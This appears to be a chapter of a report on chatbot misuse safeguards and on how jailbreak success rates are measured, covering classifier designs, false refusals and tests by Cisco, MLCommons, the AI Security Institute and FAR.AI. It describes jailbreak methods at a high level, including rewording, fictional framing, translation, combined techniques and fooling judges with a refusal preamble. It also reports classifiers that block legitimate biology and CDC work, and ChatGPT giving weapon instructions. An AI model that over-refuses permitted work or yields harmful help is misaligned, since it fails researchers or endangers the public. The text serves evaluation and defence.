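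The 2026 system saves money by checking conversations in stages. The probe screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing, so a false alarm from the probe takes extra computing but doesn't by itself block anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million requests, the system would check about 55,000 a second time and block 500.

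They compared four designs. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Extra computing (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, as rebuilt for this comparison | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
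| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most impressive result. The evidence on security is weaker than the decimal places make it look, because the last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, there would have been about four. The difference is encouraging but could partly be luck, and the gap between the last design and the two before it could easily be luck.

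Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. This comparison overstates how much the new design helps honest users. Their rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new design, such as better training or different settings. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

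Fable 5's safeguards follow the same approach but are much broader. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker tried to make several models complete short cyber tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when blocked. Anthropic reports that the attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, and the company does not regard the 5% as a sign of serious weakness.

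Anthropic published two very different indications of how much the safeguards affected honest users. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless test requests, or 0.49% with the instructions used on Claude's website. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in up to 5% of sessions. Some of the difference arises because a session can contain many requests. More of it is probably because the first test counts only cases where the user got no proper answer, and users switched to Opus 4.8 usually get one. The switch is much better than a refusal for everyday questions, but it may not be for someone who is paying for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 can't do the job.

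The margin can also grow after release. Before Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic added an improved classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests than the one it replaced.

### Who gets blocked

Safeguards have hurt biologists the most, because their legitimate work often involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because otherwise it would have had to delay the release by weeks or months.

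In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and says this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now use Fable 5 to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. But the classifier still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

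False refusals can also do harm in an emergency. Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection usually caught from rodents. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* repeats this from a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026. The Next Web article doesn't say how long the researchers were held up or whether this affected the response to the outbreak. But they were government scientists doing the work that biology safeguards are supposed to protect, and a developer could have identified them in advance.

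OpenAI seems to have worried more about refusing legitimate users. Its executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often because that could block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Journal. Starting in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and some got step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

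OpenAI also used safeguards beyond refusal training. Cunningham and colleagues describe its system as a quick filter that picks out sensitive subjects such as biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute. The Next Web reports that OpenAI added safeguards after rating GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI also banned the accounts of the people who had asked about weapons. It did not notify the authorities, according to *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. A ban alone protects OpenAI's service, but a determined person can take the same question to another company.

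Other companies face the same choice, and their models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. When the technology company Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, its attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. The Next Web, which reports the test, gives no figures for how often each model refused harmless requests.

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, hidden from users, that was meant to stop people from using it to build competing frontier models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out the day after the launch that it would make the model less effective without users knowing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but nobody outside the company could have checked the estimate. Users can complain about a refusal they can see, but an honest researcher caught by mistake would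 have had no way to know whether the safeguard had caused a bad answer. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead.

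## Attack success rates and what they count

Most tests of a chatbot's safeguards produce a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, counted as getting past the safeguards. Testers choose the requests, the attacks, the product and its settings, the number of attempts, and the judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model is the same.

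### The requests

A jailbreak test needs requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, but many collections include some that it ought to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods. One was about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. The models in that comparison complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. The original researchers counted this as unsafe, though some of it was ordinary helpfulness. Chouldechova and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and so has some interest in casting doubt on high success rates, but anyone can read the requests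 and check the findings.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found other faults in earlier collections. In AdvBench, a widely used set, 24 of the 520 requests ask how to make a bomb, so a weakness on that one subject adds almost 5 percentage points to the success rate. Another collection asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. A third asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no chatbot should have been able to supply.

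For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues wrote and collected 313 replacement questions that the major developers' models all refused. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check and safe to publish, but a high StrongREJECT score is poor evidence that a model gives dangerous help people couldn't get elsewhere.

### The attacks and the settings

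A test can only find weaknesses to the attacks the testers try. Souly and colleagues tried 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, scoring the answers from 0 to 1. No method averaged more than 0.74 on any model, and most scored far lower. But an attacker who knew all 37 and used whichever worked best for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, even within one method, the best-performing version of an attack failed on requests where other versions succeeded. A developer that fixes only the weaknesses the best version exposed may leave others open.

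Attack success rates also depend on the target's system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only that prompt. They used five prompts, unrelated to safety, that gave the model a personality such as conscientious or outgoing. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time in the default state and 58% of the time with the conscientious personality. The success rate of another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, where the default rate was 14%, telling the model to be a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to be a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

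At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Each combination had five chances to beat the default, one for each personality, which makes this result less striking. The exact wording also mattered. The agreeable personality cut the rate on Llama-2-13B from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of the same personality averaged 18.4%. Testing only the original wording would have made the agreeable personality look safer than the default, while the paraphrases made it look less safe on average.

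All seven models were small and fairly old, and the main test used only 50 requests, so we shouldn't expect swings of 56 points in Claude or ChatGPT. But many companies build products on another company's model and write their own system prompts, and the developer's test of the default model may not predict well how those versions will behave.

### The number of attempts

The previous section's figure of a 63% chance over 100 attempts comes from a simple formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

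1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, (1 − p)^n is about 0.37, which leaves 63%. With 392 attempts the chance is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which researchers reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for a rival method. The researchers had generated 392 answers per request with their own method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request with the rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

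They also sent the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on the same model. The two tests used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless anyway, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness seems to have come from repeated attempts.

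The number of attempts allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that keeps rewording a request with one that hides it in a fictional scenario. Against the open model Vicuna, rewording had a success rate of 64% and the fictional scenario 32% when rewording could draw up to 25 answers per request and the fictional scenario only one. When both could draw up to five, the fictional scenario had a success rate of 66% and rewording 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

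The formula is easy to misuse because it needs the same p for every attempt, while a published success rate is usually an average over many requests. An average of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, in which case 100 attempts at each will succeed on about 63% of the requests. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, in which case 100 attempts at each will still succeed on only 1%. Real models fall somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the formula describes individual requests well but that the average over many requests behaves differently. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats p as varying from request to request when estimating the risk from many attempts.

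Real attempts often aren't independent either. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, and worse if the developer closes their account after the third attempt.

When an attacker needs only one answer, it makes sense to count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter count, in which every attempt must succeed. If each attempt has a 50% chance, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time, and all five will succeed 3% of the time. The stricter count is more relevant when someone wants to pass a jailbreak on to others as reliable.

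### The judge

Many early studies counted an answer as a success unless it contained a stock phrase of refusal. This is easy to do, but it also counts nonsense as a success. In one study, researchers reported jailbreaking GPT-4 43% of the time by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found nothing anyone could act on.

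To find out how common this was, they had people rate 1,361 answers and compared the ratings with those of several automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Four other judges from earlier work scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high. Many of the successes reported in the literature were therefore probably of little or no use to an attacker. One reason is that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals also tended to make the model's answers worse.

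StrongREJECT's own judge is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and "refused" equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

This judge was only 0.012 too high on average.

Measured success rates still depend heavily on the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. In a sample of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. They also gave Llama 2 a set of 50 unaltered requests, repeating each one 100 times. Every request got at least one answer without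 a refusal phrase, but the StrongREJECT judge found a success for only half of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, found one for about 42%.

Judges have improved. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six on the same human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of answers and 95.2% of another, while StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The team that built JADES also compiled the first set, which may have favoured JADES, but the second set came from the team behind a competing judge.

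Overall agreement doesn't show which way a judge errs. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reports in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its automated judges agreed with people on 89.0% of answers. They wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that a judge catches and f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The measured success rate will then be, on average,

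tα + f(1 − α).

With FAR.AI's error rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems appear different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each system, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

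Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when testers keep the best of many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful and its mistakes are independent, it has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. A test that allows 100 attempts per request could therefore report a 90% success rate against a model that never gave harmful help. In practice a judge's mistakes are probably related, which would lessen the problem, but someone should still read a sample of the answers counted as successes.

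Some judges are also easy to fool. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a dedicated classifier and three general chat models on 596 human-labelled answers. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but flagged too many harmless ones, while the chat models caught 6% to 65%. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start. A chatbot that apologises before giving harmful help might therefore score as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds that judges can fail on answers unlike those used to validate them, and new attacks and new models often produce such answers.

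### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Cisco's test, the source of the 8% to 88% range in the previous section, dates from May 2026 and is one of the largest recent tests of closed models. For the test, reported in *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each of 15 models 2,006 single messages. They also analysed 6,986 attacks from 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could try something else after a refusal. Cisco stands to gain if customers decide that models need extra protection, because it sells AI security products under the name AI Defense. It hosts its public ranking of models on that product's website.

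| Model | Single messages | Longer conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
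| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Between 12.18% and 16.20% of the attacks in conversations succeeded against each of the other six models, which were four versions of Claude and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 looked almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 when tested with single messages, but it failed more than twice as often in conversations. The clearest result concerns Grok 4.1 Fast, which customers can run with or without a reasoning mode that lets the model work through a problem before answering. Turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate in conversations by about 45 percentage points. The model and the test were otherwise the same, so the drop is hard to attribute to anything else. Customers who switch reasoning off to get faster answers may not know how this affects safety.

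The comparison between single messages and conversations is harder to interpret, because the two tests used different methods and seem to have covered different subjects. Failures on single messages were most common for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the conversations included requests about murder, bomb threats and system prompts. Amazon's three Nova models did much better in conversations, which would be strange if the tests differed only in length, because an attacker in a conversation can begin with the same message and then keep trying. The last column of the table therefore combines the effect of a longer conversation with the effects of other differences, and we can't tell how large each is.

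The percentages for conversations give the share of attacks that succeeded. An average conversation contained nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. Conley and Chang's margins of error assume that attacks are independent, but attacks within one conversation are probably related, so the true margins are likely wider. The ranking of models with rates between 11% and 16% means little.

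These rates also don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers, because Cisco deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters of a finished product. Conley and Chang reused the verdicts on each answer from Cisco's earlier evaluation without rechecking them.

The 88% is the success rate for one model with reasoning off, averaged over subjects that included the misuse of brands. The Next Web left out most of this context and put the figure in a headline about bioweapon queries, so a reader could easily conclude that 88% of attempts to get help with biological weapons had worked. Across all the models, success rates in conversations ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so an average over subjects is a poor guide to any one subject.

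### The MLCommons benchmark and the resilience gap

One way to make success rates easier to interpret is to put the same requests to a model with and without a jailbreak and report the difference. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, took this approach in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define the resilience gap as

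share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack.

The test used eight open models and 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects. Reviewers picked the requests from a larger pool that most models had answered safely in a preliminary test but at least two had not. The attacks were 11 known jailbreak methods, each limited to a single message. The share of safe answers fell 7.57 percentage points, from 88.92% without an attack to 81.35% with one.

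Similar attack success rates can mean different things depending on how often the models give unsafe answers without an attack. Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers to 16.67% of requests about violent crime and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. Without an attack, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The jailbreaks raised the rate more than tenfold for violent crime, while the rate for sexual content was slightly lower under attack.

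Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps overall. They may have refused because they recognised the jailbreaks. They may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or given harmful answers in a disguised form that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If the models failed to understand the requests, more capable successors may be less safe, as GPT-4 was with encoded requests.

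A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. One that gives unsafe answers 30% of the time with or without an attack has a gap of zero, but it is much less safe in both conditions than one whose rate rises from 1% to 10% under attack, a gap of nine points. MLCommons therefore also grades each model on its rate of unsafe answers.

The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. When Maple and colleagues checked it against 859 human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate of false alarms, even a perfect model would have 37.9% of its answers flagged as unsafe, but the benchmark's overall figures are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark itself, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. That lower rate is reassuring, but nobody can use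 the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

Subtracting one rate from the other removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common in both. Answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests, so some of the 7.57 points may come from the judge's errors. The fall from the 19.8 points MLCommons reported in an earlier version is not evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

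### What to ask of a published percentage

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates that the inventors of an attack had reported, even with the original descriptions in front of them. A reader who has only a headline can't hope to do better, but the full report of a good test should answer these questions:

- What is it a percentage of: attempts, requests or conversations?
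- Should a sensible chatbot refuse these requests, and how many did this one answer without a jailbreak?
- Did the testers attack the finished product or the bare model, and with what settings?
- How many attempts did each request get, and how well did the unaltered request do with the same number?
- Who or what judged the answers, and how often was it wrong in each direction for this particular model and attack?
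- How large is the margin of error, and does the tester gain from a high or a low figure?

The same questions apply to the very low attack success rates that developers publish for their own products. A developer can get a low figure by testing only old attacks, allowing only one attempt per request or using a judge that misses many harmful answers.

One dangerous answer, confirmed by someone who understands the subject, proves that a safeguard can fail, so not every finding needs a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it only aims to show that a weakness exists. But a tester needs rates measured in the same way to claim that one company's chatbot is safer than another's, or that an update has fixed the problem.

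## Universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one

Testers can jailbreak almost any chatbot if they keep trying, so a successful jailbreak shows little about how strong a product's safeguards are. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, which took minutes for some systems and hours for others. Testers have therefore begun to measure how much time or money an attacker would need to find one.

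A safeguard that only slows attackers down can still be worth having. The Institute points out that models with any given ability get cheaper to build over time, so it becomes harder to ensure that they all have good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, giving governments and companies time to prepare. If the aim is delay, it makes sense to measure how much an attacker has to spend.

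### Why a reusable method matters more than one answer

A harmful project usually takes many answers, and a jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity for this reason, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), because serious help there takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that attackers' costs would rise exponentially if they needed a separate jailbreak for each turn.

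This is only true if a single failure ends the whole job. Suppose a job takes 50 turns and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards on each one. The chance of succeeding on all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But an attacker who can retry a turn after a refusal needs only about 56 tries on average to finish the job. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on account bans or other measures that stop people from retrying.

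OpenAI takes a similar view of biological misuse. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its safeguards. But its threat model covers experts as well as novices, and an expert may be missing only one piece of information, so counting universal jailbreaks understates the risk from experts.

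Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without having to find one themselves. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain FAR.AI tested. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects the public only until one gets out. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer fixes the weakness.

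### Three definitions

The Institute uses "universal jailbreak" to mean an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. It doesn't specify what percentage of requests must succeed, but it reports that the attacks it found reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one domain, which is 54 requests. Elsewhere, the report sets the threshold at "greater than 75%", as does FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The difference matters only for a jailbreak that worked on exactly 54 requests. FAR.AI looks at one domain at a time because different domains attract different attackers. People who write ransomware are not usually the people who build bombs,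 according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

Anthropic used a stricter definition in its 2025 competition, where a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten test questions. A jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests would be universal under FAR.AI's definition, but it has only about a 6% chance of getting all ten answers (0.75^10). A developer's report that nobody found a universal jailbreak is therefore more impressive under FAR.AI's definition. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for a serious jailbreak, more than five of eight questions, is close to FAR.AI's.

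FAR.AI's definition is less demanding than the Institute's in one respect, because FAR.AI checks that an answer is detailed and relevant but doesn't check that it is correct.

### Expert time: from minutes to hours

The Institute compared two leading systems, which it doesn't name, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

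This is a big improvement, but it concerns only two systems, and the two times aren't directly comparable because the experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying somebody else's attack and the seven hours inventing one. A developer could achieve much of the increase just by blocking attacks already public. But the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, so most people may find the second system much harder to break than the experts did.

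Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and some recent systems failed against basic attacks that anyone could look up. More capable models were not reliably safer. When the Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

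The Institute later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The six-hour result doesn't show that safeguards have stopped improving since the seven-hour result, because the earlier test was about biology rather than hacking.

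### FAR.AI's test of four models

Expert time is hard to compare between companies because experts differ in skill and improve with practice. In tests published on 29 July 2026, FAR.AI instead used an automated toolkit to run the same attacks against every model, and expressed the results in dollars. The four main models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

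The toolkit contains 67 techniques. FAR.AI adapted most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of its own. Of the 67, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 strengthen it, disguise it or follow up on the answer. The techniques usually work only in combination, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together.

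The 360 harmful requests, which FAR.AI calls attacker goals, cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions that ask for dangerous information, and half openly state a harmful aim. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question. FAR.AI put every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none. The developers clearly meant their models to refuse these requests, so the test measures jailbreaks rather than differences in policy.

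Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested combinations in three stages. A combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 others, and finally on at least 54 of all 72. A jailbreak that passed in several domains counts once in this table.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
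|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, but all 500 failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are better evidence of a real difference between the models than the dollar figures are.

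Random and expert combinations tended to succeed against the same models in the same domains. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. A developer may therefore be able to find its weakest domains with cheap random testing before it pays an expert. Expert combinations were more likely than random ones to work in several domains at once.

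Without a jailbreak, all four models refused every request that stated a harmful aim. With a jailbreak, these requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Gleave suggests developers may not bother to protect against stated intent because an attacker can always reword the request, but he also thinks they are missing an easy improvement.

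FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its automated judges may be part of the reason, since they missed a third of the real jailbreaks in that domain. If those misses were random, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 48 on average and have less than a 10% chance of reaching 54. But the same judges found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, and there is also direct evidence of stronger safeguards. Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked 81% to 100% of plain biology requests before the model answered, compared with 0% to 39% in the other domains.

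Gleave says this is because companies began with biology, where they had made voluntary commitments, and safeguards take about a year to get right. Harmful questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge about manufacturing has ordinary industrial uses. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every domain except biology.

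The biology results also contradict part of FAR.AI's own publicity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The costs of $58 and $278 are simple averages:

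average cost = money spent on testing / number of universal jailbreaks found.

FAR.AI must have spent about $3,650 on random search against Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at an average of $58) and about $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at an average of $278). Gemini's average cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times Grok's, partly because random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks in Grok and partly because Gemini cost more to test. A company could therefore make its model appear harder to jailbreak by raising its prices, without improving its safeguards.

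The estimate for Gemini is also uncertain because it rests on only 18 finds. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 28 in 1,000, which would put the average cost between about $180 and $440. The same calculation for Grok gives about $46 to $74, so Grok would still be cheaper to break.

The average doesn't quite answer the question an attacker would ask, which is how much it costs to find the first jailbreak. Many of the 63 may also be small variations on the same idea. The technical appendix of *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore includes a second estimate. It assumes an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on more requests, up to 103 in all, to make sure they are reliable. The expected cost is

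c × [8 + 95s] × n × r,

where c is the cost of one request, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, n is the number of combinations the attacker expects to go through, and r is a correction for near-duplicates.

For example, suppose a request costs 2 cents and 10% of combinations pass the first check. The attacker will make 17.5 requests per combination on average, which costs 35 cents. If one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak, finding the first one will cost about $17.50. If the successful combinations overlap and amount to half as many distinct ideas, r is 2 and the estimate doubles to $35.

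FAR.AI's estimates by this method are higher than the simple averages for Grok and mostly higher for Gemini.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The choice of method changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI calls cyber Grok's weakest domain in its announcement, based on a simple average of $24. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random search succeeded. One possible explanation is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, which lower the average but which the second method discounts. When FAR.AI varied the assumptions behind the second method, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

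Neither method includes the cost of building the toolkit or replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures assume an attacker who already has its tools, and that for anyone else they only show which models are harder to break. Someone starting from nothing would need more than $58. But someone with the red-teamer's experience would waste much less money on combinations that don't work.

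### What can be inferred from finding nothing

FAR.AI can't calculate an average for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would have to divide by zero. It can, however, put a limit on how common universal jailbreaks are. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of testing 1,000 random ones and finding none would be

(1 − p)^1000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

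If 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, an attacker would have to try about 330 on average to find one. FAR.AI puts the cost at $14,200 and says it is 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This claim is too strong, because the limit applies to the average cost and some attackers will spend less. At that rate, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations.

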